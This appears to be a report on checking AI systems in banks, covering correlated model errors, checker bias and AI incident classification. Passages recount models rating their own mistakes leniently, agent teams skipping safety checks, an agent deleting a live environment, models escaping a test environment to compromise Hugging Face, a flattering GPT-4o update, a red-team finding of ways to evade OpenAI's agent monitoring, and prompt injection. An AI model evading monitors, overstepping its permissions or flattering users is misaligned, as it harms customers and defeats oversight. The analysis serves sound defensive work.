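Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

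*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also reports that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that accuracy did not explain this. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

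Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the models that erred tended to choose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 maths problems. All 67 got the same 17 wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those.

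### How much does a different supplier help?

On the best current evidence, using a checker from a different supplier helps a little. In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a supplier and 0.46 across suppliers on a mix of easier questions. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If each model misses 10% of errors, changing the checker's supplier raises the share of the maker's errors that it catches from 42% to 49% on the easier mix and from 54% to 56% on the harder set.

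Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found no gain in independence from using models from different suppliers. They had six leading models and five small open-weight ones choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs with a known right choice, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for each pair's difficulty for the small models left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged.

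The errors of leading and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, close to the independence a bank wants, but an open-weight checker would raise many false alarms. The average leading model misjudged 11 pairs in 100, and the average open-weight model misjudged 34. From these averages, a second leading model from another supplier would dispute about 6 of the first one's 11 wrong verdicts and about 6 of its 89 right ones. An open-weight model would also dispute about 6 of the wrong verdicts, but about 29 of the right ones. Somebody would have to settle every dispute. On harder material, a weak checker may also miss the errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify mistakes in stronger models' mathematics.

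These studies mostly compare models that answer the same question, whereas a checker reviews finished work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57% of the errors, while two by Opus 4.6 found 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The 57% also came from one of the more favourable pairings of runs, and other mixed pairs found as little as 45%.

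*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of checking, covering 37 open-weight models. A checker from another model family improved results more than one from the same family, and a model checking its own answers improved them least.

### Models go easy on their own work

The worst choice of checker is therefore the model that did the work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four suppliers answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being shown which model wrote each one. A strong model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared that rank with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places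 on average. Hiding the models' names does not remove this bias, which was slightly smaller when the names were shown.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) examined whether a checker lets through its own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, which is the question that matters most to a bank. Every checker tested did so on medical image questions, even though it was not told who had written the answers.

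Whether the check takes place in a new conversation also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code patches the models had just written, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In new conversations, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. In the same conversation, the AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.92, and in one setting models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Song found a much smaller benefit from a fresh session, which could be due to chance, but starting one takes so little effort that the bank should do it anyway.

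### More agents, less checking

Adding agents can also make each one check less thoroughly than it would alone. In humans, psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. For example, a bystander is less likely to help when others are present.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

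With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A supplier's safety tests on a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave, and so are the team's results on a different task.

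The transcripts suggest that teams did worse on the sepsis task because their agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across the five models from 24 points to 4, which could be chance. On the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

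Review did not reliably restore the single agent's results. The researchers tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the more capable models. The most reliable fix was for the manager to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points, but the effect varied across models. The specification alone added 15 points. The agents did not check more, so it apparently worked by making them more cautious.

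A bank can't copy the safety lead unchanged, because an agent that can rewrite any part of a system and also decides whether the system is safe has the concentrated power that the maker-checker rule forbids. The bank could let the lead block a release or send work back, and require somebody else to approve the lead's own edits. Nobody has tested whether this weaker lead works as well. The experiments also used only Claude models, on tasks designed to have conflicting goals.

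### The human checker

People's errors may be less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters, but that range comes from other research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

A human checker keeps this advantage only if they form an opinion before seeing the machine's. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Seeing the suggestions made the radiologists' errors correlate with the errors in the suggestions. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced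 radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Rare errors are also easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Approving refunds is a different task, but someone who has just approved 99 valid refunds is in a similar position.

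Volume is also a problem, because a bank with 100,000 complaints a year has about 400 per working day. Reading each one properly, at two minutes each, takes more than 13 hours, the work of nearly two full-time employees. One person who spends ten seconds on each finishes in just over an hour, and the approval log looks the same. The bank can guard against rushed approvals by making refunds wait in a queue and by recording how long each approval took.

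A second AI checker is more useful here as a filter than as an approver. At the dispute rates calculated above for two leading models, it would send staff about 46 refunds a day, and the maker would be wrong in about half of them. Staff could manage that load, and errors would be common enough to keep them attentive. An open-weight checker would send them about 140 a day, and the maker would be wrong in fewer than one in five.

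When both models make the same error, the filter doesn't send the case to staff. At those rates, this happens in about 5 of every 100 cases, so staff should also check a sample of the refunds on which the models agree, as they would in a parallel run. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign, and the bank could sample those cases more heavily.

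### Building a check that errs differently

An ordinary program is the cheapest independent checker. It can confirm that the customer paid the fee, that the refund is no larger than the fee, that the money goes back to the same account and that nobody has already refunded it. Such a program may have bugs, but they don't come from the text the maker was trained on, and testers can check the program in the usual way. It can't decide whether a complaint about confusing advice deserves €20. The bank should use it for every question that has a definite answer and use the models for the rest.

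Maker and checker can also work from different information. In a refund system, for example, the maker could read the customer's message, while the checker sees the account history, the policy and the proposed refund, but neither the message nor the maker's reasoning. A persuasive story or hidden instruction in the message then reaches only the maker. There is little direct evidence that withholding information helps. When Song hid the original requirements from reviewers, the two weaker models scored 2 to 3 points higher and the strongest did not improve. Withholding too much can also hide the error, as with Anthropic's caching bug, which a newer model found once it had all the relevant code. Giving the checker a source that the maker lacked is safer than only withholding information.

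Whatever the design, the bank needs to measure how much its checker catches. Song's data show why it can't estimate this from how often two checkers agree. Of 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. GPT-5.4 thus found 62.5% of the errors that Claude found. If the two were independent, it would have found 62.5% of all the errors, which implies a total of about 102, with 17 missed by both. Both actually missed 65.

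Seeded errors avoid this mistake because the bank knows how many there are. Each month it puts 100 wrong refunds in the checker's queue, marked so that the payment software never pays them. If the checker stops 70, its detection rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 79%. If it also stopped 35 real errors that month, there were probably about 50 in total, and the bank paid about 15 of them.

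The seeded errors have to resemble the real ones. Khullar and colleagues found that tests on fixed examples written by others can overstate how well a model monitors its own work. So the bank should seed wrong refunds that its maker has proposed in the past, in the format the checker normally sees. Seeding also works for human checkers, who then see errors more often.

Customers can't test their supplier's own controls this way, and a flaw in those controls may affect both maker and checker. Outside assessors can look at some of them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that supervisors station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have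 less access and more limited rights to publish.

According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports a three-week test in which two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

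These assessors, unlike a bank supervisor's examiners, need the company's consent to get access. A bank that relies on their reports should find out which systems were outside the agreed scope, whether the reports mark the company's redactions, and how long publication was delayed.

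## How is an incident recognised and classified when nothing has stopped working?

When the maker and checker both miss an error, the bank can still correct it later if somebody notices it and reports an incident. Staff then give the incident a category and a severity, which assumes a visible event with a start and an end. But a learned system may get slightly worse and keep running, leaving staff with no event to report.

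### Event types and severity

The Basel Committee sorts operational losses into seven event types.

| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | An employee moves a customer's money to their own account |
| External fraud | A stranger pays with a stolen card number |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | A dismissed employee wins a discrimination case |
| Clients, products and business practices | The bank sells savers an unsuitable product |
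| Damage to physical assets | A flood ruins a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | The payment system is down for an afternoon |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk pays the wrong account |

The European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, kept these types in its new classification. Its *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025) splits them into 26 narrower categories. Each loss goes into exactly one category but can carry several flags for features that cut across categories, such as a cyber attack or the involvement of an outside supplier. Two categories concern models. "Model methodology" belongs to clients, products and business practices, and "model implementation and use" to execution, delivery and process management. Larger banks must keep ten years of records, but only for losses of at least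 €20,000, or €100,000 in some cases.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds for classifying an incident as major under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The incident must affect a critical service, for example one that requires a licence, and meet at least two thresholds from a list covering clients and transactions, reputation, duration, geography, data and cost. If an attacker has broken in and data may be lost, no second threshold is needed.

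### Five hundred more mistakes a day

Suppose a large card issuer uses a learned system, a claims assistant, to decide whether to refund customers who dispute a payment. It decides 50,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Then the error rate rises to 3%, so it makes 1,500 wrong decisions a day instead of 1,000. No error message appears, and customers get their answers as quickly as before.

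To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the whole rise happens on day 1, although it might take weeks. We also assume that half of the extra mistakes are refusals of valid claims and half are payments of invalid ones, that every claim comes from a different customer, that each mistake costs the issuer €60, and that the service counts as critical.

| Threshold | What the extra mistakes add up to | When they meet it |
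|---|---|---|
| Critical service down for more than 2 hours | No downtime | Never |
| Incident lasts more than 24 hours | It continues until somebody fixes it | Day 2 |
| More than 10% of the service's clients affected | 250 wrongly refused customers among 50,000 claimants a day, or 0.5% | Never |
| More than 100,000 clients affected | 250 a day | Day 401 |
| Affected transactions exceed 10% of the daily average | 500 a day, against a limit of 5,000 | Day 11 if the issuer adds up the days, never if it compares each day separately |
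| Costs above €100,000, or likely to exceed it | €15,000 a day for wrongly refused claims, €30,000 with wrongly paid ones | Day 7 or day 4, or earlier if staff expect the costs to mount |
| Impact in two or more EU countries | Depends on where the customers live | Day 1, if they live in several |
| Media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients | Some refused customers complain | When staff connect the complaints to one incident |
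| Harm to data | No loss or unauthorised change | Never |

The two cost figures differ because the Commission's list of costs includes staff time and compensation to customers but does not clearly cover refunds paid by mistake.

An issuer with customers in two countries would have a major incident on day 2, and an issuer serving a single country would have one within a week, so the thresholds are not too high for this kind of failure. The duration and geography thresholds may even be too low, because a rise of a tenth of a percentage point would meet both just as quickly. But the thresholds apply only once somebody has recognised an incident, and the last column assumes that somebody has been counting since day 1.

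The weekly review proposed for the complaints agent checks 100 random cases and raises an alarm at six errors. It would be slow to detect the claims assistant's mistakes. At an error rate of 3%, it has an 8% chance of raising the alarm in any given week, so it would take about 12 weeks on average. By then the claims assistant would have made about 42,000 extra mistakes, costing about €2.5 million. None of them would appear in the loss records, because each costs €60 and the minimum for recording a loss is €20,000. If they were recorded as a single event, they would pass that minimum on day 1.

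Late detection can also make an incident look shorter. If a firm cannot determine when an incident began, it counts the duration from detection. An issuer that found the problem in week 12 and fixed it the same afternoon could then report an incident of a few hours. The European Commission limits this by requiring a firm that learns the incident began earlier to count from the first record of it in logs or other data. The issuer's stored decisions count as such data, but somebody has to check them.

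Failures that come and go are also hard to classify. Firms must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, share an apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. If the claims assistant performs badly for a week in March and another in May, and nobody knows why, staff have no basis for treating the two as one incident.

### Cause, event and effect

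ORX, an association whose member banks and insurers share loss data, tells members to classify each loss by the event that triggered it. ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) adds separate lists of causes and impacts. Risk managers draw this as a bow tie, with causes on the left, the event at the knot and impacts on the right.

Three incidents at technology companies show how hard it can be to identify the event that links causes to consequences. None of the companies is a bank, so the Basel event types below are only those a bank might have chosen.

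| Incident | Cause | Event | Effect | Possible Basel types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flattering GPT-4o update | Several training changes together weakened a signal that had limited flattery | ChatGPT encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulses | Risk of harm to users, and a rollback | Clients, products and business practices; or execution, if the release process is to blame |
| The decline of Claude Code | A lower effort setting, a caching bug and a word limit | The agent wrote worse code and forgot its reasons | Wasted work and weeks of complaints | Clients, products and business practices for the setting; system failure for the bug; execution for the word limit |
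| The Kiro outage at Amazon | An agent had broad permissions and needed no second approval | It deleted a live environment | A cost-reporting service was down for 13 hours | Business disruption and system failures; or execution, if an employee's error is to blame |

In the Claude Code case, users saw one decline, but its three causes point to three different event types. An employee filing the incident in late March could not have chosen among these types, because Anthropic had not yet found the causes.

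An incident can be hard to classify even when a service stops, as in the Kiro outage. A blog post reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) blames an agent with too much autonomy, while Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. These accounts are compatible, because the agent caused the outage by deleting an environment, and misconfigured access controls could explain why it was able to.

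The EBA considered recording causes separately but decided against it, reasoning that its categories and flags already give enough detail to identify the main ones. That is reasonable for the fee program, whose fault took an hour to find, but it works badly for the claims assistant, because the right category depends on a cause that may stay unknown for months. If the model is poor, the loss belongs under model methodology. If the model is good but the issuer uses it on claims it doesn't suit, the loss belongs under model implementation and use. Someone who looks first at the customers who were refused might choose "client mistreatment". Staff should therefore pick a provisional category from what they can observe and correct it after the investigation.

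### A flag, new categories or a list of harms

One proposal is to keep the existing event types and mark the incidents that involve AI. Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* describes an "AI/ML" flag in the ORX taxonomy, which staff can attach to an incident whatever its event type, cause or impact. The main advantage is that old and new losses stay comparable. A wrong refund by an AI agent and a wrong refund by a clerk go into the same category, so the bank can see which makes more mistakes and what those mistakes cost.

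Cyber risk provides a precedent. The EBA had planned a category for cyber losses but removed it after consultation because such losses can fall under many event types, and it now uses a flag instead. ORX's *The power of a common language* offers some early evidence that flags are useful. It reports that in the first round of data under ORX's new taxonomy, many material risks, such as supplier failures, became visible only through narrower categories and flags. ORX is promoting its own taxonomy, however, and describes the data as partial.

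Flagging AI incidents works only if the person filing the incident knows that AI was involved. The EBA's list has no AI flag, although specialists quoted in Risk.net's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* think the flags will help banks track AI. The closest, the model risk flag, attaches automatically to both model categories, so it doesn't distinguish a language model from an old credit-scoring formula.

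Banks could also create new categories. Deloitte lists several risks that it thinks fit no top-level ORX category, including invented facts, unintended behaviour and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. Separate categories would be useful because these failures need different remedies. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the bank might restrict its answers to approved text, whereas an attack through a customer's message calls for tighter permissions. A single AI flag would cover both incidents without showing which remedy is needed. Banks also needn't wait for large losses before adding a category. The EBA kept some small categories because it expected losses in them to grow.

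But most of Deloitte's examples are causes rather than events. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, the event is that the bank misinforms a customer, which an employee can also do. Another example, relying on AI so much that staff lose their judgement, could cause almost any type of event. These causes are worth recording in a separate field, which staff can leave blank until they know the cause.

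The EU's AI Act classifies an AI incident or malfunction as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

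The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction. A system also malfunctions if it performs worse than its technical documentation states. If the stated error rate is 2%, a rate of 3% is a malfunction even though the system never stopped. These criteria are useful for silent failures because nobody has to find the cause before filing a report.

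The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a similar list of harms, and the Commission wants to match its framework where possible. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard". Its definition of an incident also covers a "series of events", which suits an error rate that rises gradually. The OECD counts less severe harm as an ordinary incident, whereas the AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents.

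The AI Act would still probably not cover the claims assistant. High-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring and sorting job applications, and deciding card disputes doesn't clearly match any of them. Even in a high-risk system, scattered wrong refusals of €60 would hardly count as serious harm to property. They might count as a breach of fundamental rights if they fell mainly on customers with names from a certain region, since the draft guidance gives that example for credit scoring. The issuer would need error rates by group to notice this pattern. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that for financial firms already subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

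Nobody has to report incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the law that postponed most of the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty begins on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bank still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft.

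Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI told the European regulator about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

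A bank can combine the approaches. Event types with an AI flag suit its loss records because they keep its loss history intact. Harm is the better basis for severity because staff can often estimate it before they know what went wrong.

### Would two people file the same incident alike?

There seems to be no published study of how often two people independently assign an AI incident to the same category. The nearest evidence is Risk.net's *Tall order*, which reports that banks vary in how they classify ordinary losses, even though the Basel types are about two decades old. AI probably makes classification less consistent. Deloitte gives examples of AI incidents that could each fall under two or more ORX categories.

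Even one person classifying incidents alone can find that a case fits two categories. Iyer sorts documented incidents into six groups. One incident is a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Iyer filed it under disputed ownership but notes that it fits equally well under autonomous action.

A bank can measure its own consistency cheaply by having two employees classify the same 50 incidents without conferring. Suppose they agree on 70% of them, and that chance alone would produce agreement on 30%. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

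κ = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57

That is moderate agreement. If kappa is much lower for AI incidents than for others, a rise in one category may reflect which staff were on duty to classify incidents rather than a real increase.

Public databases have a different weakness, which is that they can include only what somebody outside the company noticed, recognised as AI and wrote about. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much they miss, but they probably miss some kinds of failure more than others. The Kiro outage lasted 13 hours and was newsworthy. The claims assistant would wrongly refuse 250 customers a day, but each would see only one refusal and could not tell that the error rate had risen. A bank that uses such a database to decide which failures to prepare for will therefore pay too much attention to dramatic ones.

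Internal records have gaps too. Kapel and colleagues found that engineers at ING gave paperwork lower priority during incidents. If nobody declares an incident, there is no form to fill in.

### Declaring an incident without an outage

The first fix is to treat a measured drop in quality as an incident in itself. The issuer can borrow the Commission's idea of a malfunction and write the accepted error rate, here 2%, into the system's approval. Staff would then open an incident whenever the weekly sample gives good evidence that the error rate is higher, even if nobody can explain why.

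The sample has to be large enough to detect a rise in the error rate. If staff check 1,000 random decisions a week and open an incident at 31 or more errors, they have a 45% chance of detecting a rise to 3% in any given week, so detection takes about two weeks on average instead of 12. They would raise a false alarm roughly once every 18 months. At two minutes per decision, the check takes 33 hours a week, or about one full-time job, which costs far less than the €30,000 a day lost to extra mistakes.

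Severity can then depend on the number of extra wrong decisions and the harm each does. At 500 such decisions a day, the issuer might inform the head of claims after a day and the board's risk committee after a week. These internal limits also cover failures with no downtime, but they don't replace the legal thresholds.

Complaints may reveal the problem sooner than sampling. Suppose the issuer normally gets 250 complaints a day and one in ten wrongly refused customers complains. The extra 250 wrong refusals a day then add 25 complaints. That increase is hard to notice on a single day, because chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 16. Over a week, the total rises from 1,750 to 1,925, while chance typically moves it by only about 42. Complaint numbers also vary with holidays and news, so the alarm threshold needs some margin. Complaints won't help staff find invalid claims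 that the assistant paid, since those customers have no reason to complain. Staff should tag complaints by the system that made the decision, or the extra 175 will be hard to spot among complaints about everything else.

Agents need alerts based on what they did. Iyer notes that ordinary alerts respond to error messages, error rates and missed service targets, and an agent that successfully deletes the wrong database produces none of these at that moment. Iyer proposes alerts for unexpected chains of actions, breaches of a tool's agreed behaviour, agents that gain permissions during a task, and irreversible actions outside their declared scope. Some of these need a person or another model to interpret the agent's actions, and a model may misread them. Others are simple enough for a program to raise, such as an alert whenever an agent deletes anything in a live system or pays the same customer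 twice in a day. Iyer argues from a model of how teams work, so it is unclear how many real incidents these alerts would catch.

Near misses are also worth recording, and the OECD's "hazard" is a useful name for them. If the complaints agent tries to refund €5,000 and the payment software blocks it for exceeding the €50 cap, the bank loses nothing but learns that the agent sometimes attempts such refunds. Blocked attempts are likely to be more common than losses, so a change in their number may show up earlier. Software can count the familiar kinds, so staff need to read only the new ones.

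Finally, the incident form should have two boxes for the start date, one for the earliest plausible date and one for the latest. The usual form has only one, and staff who don't know when the problem started tend to enter the day they noticed it. They can narrow the range by checking stored decisions from earlier weeks. If the claims assistant got worse at some point between 1 and 22 March, the estimated number of extra mistakes varies by 10,500 depending on the date. When the issuer reopens refused claims, it should go back to 1 March, because customers who were wrongly refused in those three weeks may never complain.

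## Can an investigation find the root cause of a learned behaviour?

Root-cause analysis of an incident needs a failure that investigators can reproduce, a chain of events they can trace back, and a cause they can remove. Investigators of the fee program had all three within an hour, because anyone could enter 5,000 yen and follow the calculation back to the misplaced comparison.

### Replaying a failure that comes and goes

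Suppose the complaints agent refunds €45 to a customer who never paid a fee. An investigator submits the same complaint again, and this time the agent refuses. If the agent makes this mistake in 1% of runs, the investigator has only a 63% chance of seeing it in 100 replays (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). As in acceptance testing, a 95% chance requires 299 runs. A few correct answers therefore don't show that the original report was wrong, or that a repair has worked.

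Investigators can test a suspected cause by comparing failure rates with and without it. Suppose they suspect a paragraph in the refund policy, which the agent reads before it decides. They replay the complaint 1,000 times with the paragraph and get 10 wrong refunds, then 1,000 times without it and get 2. If the paragraph made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. A split of 10 to 5 would be weak evidence, because chance would produce one at least that uneven about 30% of the time. If investigators test ten factors that have no effect, they also have up to a one-in-three chance of finding a split as uneven as 10 to 2 for at least one of them. They should repeat the test on any factor that stands out.

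A replay is only useful if it recreates the original run, so the bank has to store the exact prompt, retrieved documents, tool results, settings and model version. It can't replay the run if the supplier has retired that version.

### Three bugs behind one decline

For several weeks in August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers. The company's account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), traces the decline to three overlapping faults.

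| Fault | What went wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September |
| Server configuration | Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had syntax errors | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | From late August, with rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

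When Claude chooses a token, the software first narrows the choice to the most likely candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them, which was supposed to make errors only among the least likely ones. The bug in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely candidate.

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. An engineer who tried a user's prompt in 100 new conversations would have had only about a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server even once, and the answer might still have looked fine. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could get bad answers throughout a conversation while most others noticed nothing. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which made the fault much more common.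 In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, but Anthropic had no clear way to link user reports to recent changes and did not immediately connect the complaints to this one.

The overlap between the faults made them harder to diagnose. A Sonnet 4 user in the last days of August could have encountered the first two faults and probably the third. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the company's description of a mix of reports that "didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two separate issues on 9 September, and the full report eight days later described three. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers'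 access to conversations that users had not reported.

The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. The same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related fault that occasionally dropped tokens. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been masking.

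All three causes were ordinary faults in code and settings that people had written, and none involved the model's parameters. Anthropic corrected the routing, restored the server configuration and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also rolled back the suspect code for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the compiler fault on that model. The diagnosis for Sonnet 4 is therefore based on its similarity to Haiku 3.5, where the fault was confirmed.

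Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, since a short program can check that the most likely token always stays among the candidates. The April 2026 faults in Claude Code were also hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm one of them. Variable output delayed the investigation in both cases, but the defects could still be found.

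### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models learned to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors more and more often. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming.

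With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions. A second analysis found that it was concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as without that personality.

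OpenAI then looked at the rewards used in training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the remaining third of mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from Nerdy training. It also described how reused text could strengthen the habit. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model produces more of these, and some of its outputs become examples for later training.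 The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Staff also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (TidBITS, 2026) describes its writer's long ChatGPT conversation in early May, which was full of goblins, including a "file-format goblin". This is one user's experience, and the instruction he quotes was for Codex, not ChatGPT.

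### What the goblin investigation proves

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but most of its links rest on correlations.

| Link | Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy prompt brings out the words | 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of responses | People who choose Nerdy may ask different questions, though hardly different enough for a gap this large |
| The Nerdy reward favoured the words | Higher scores for creature outputs in 76.2% of datasets | Those outputs may have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage |
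| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other answers | Mentions rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt | Another reward or source of data may have raised both |
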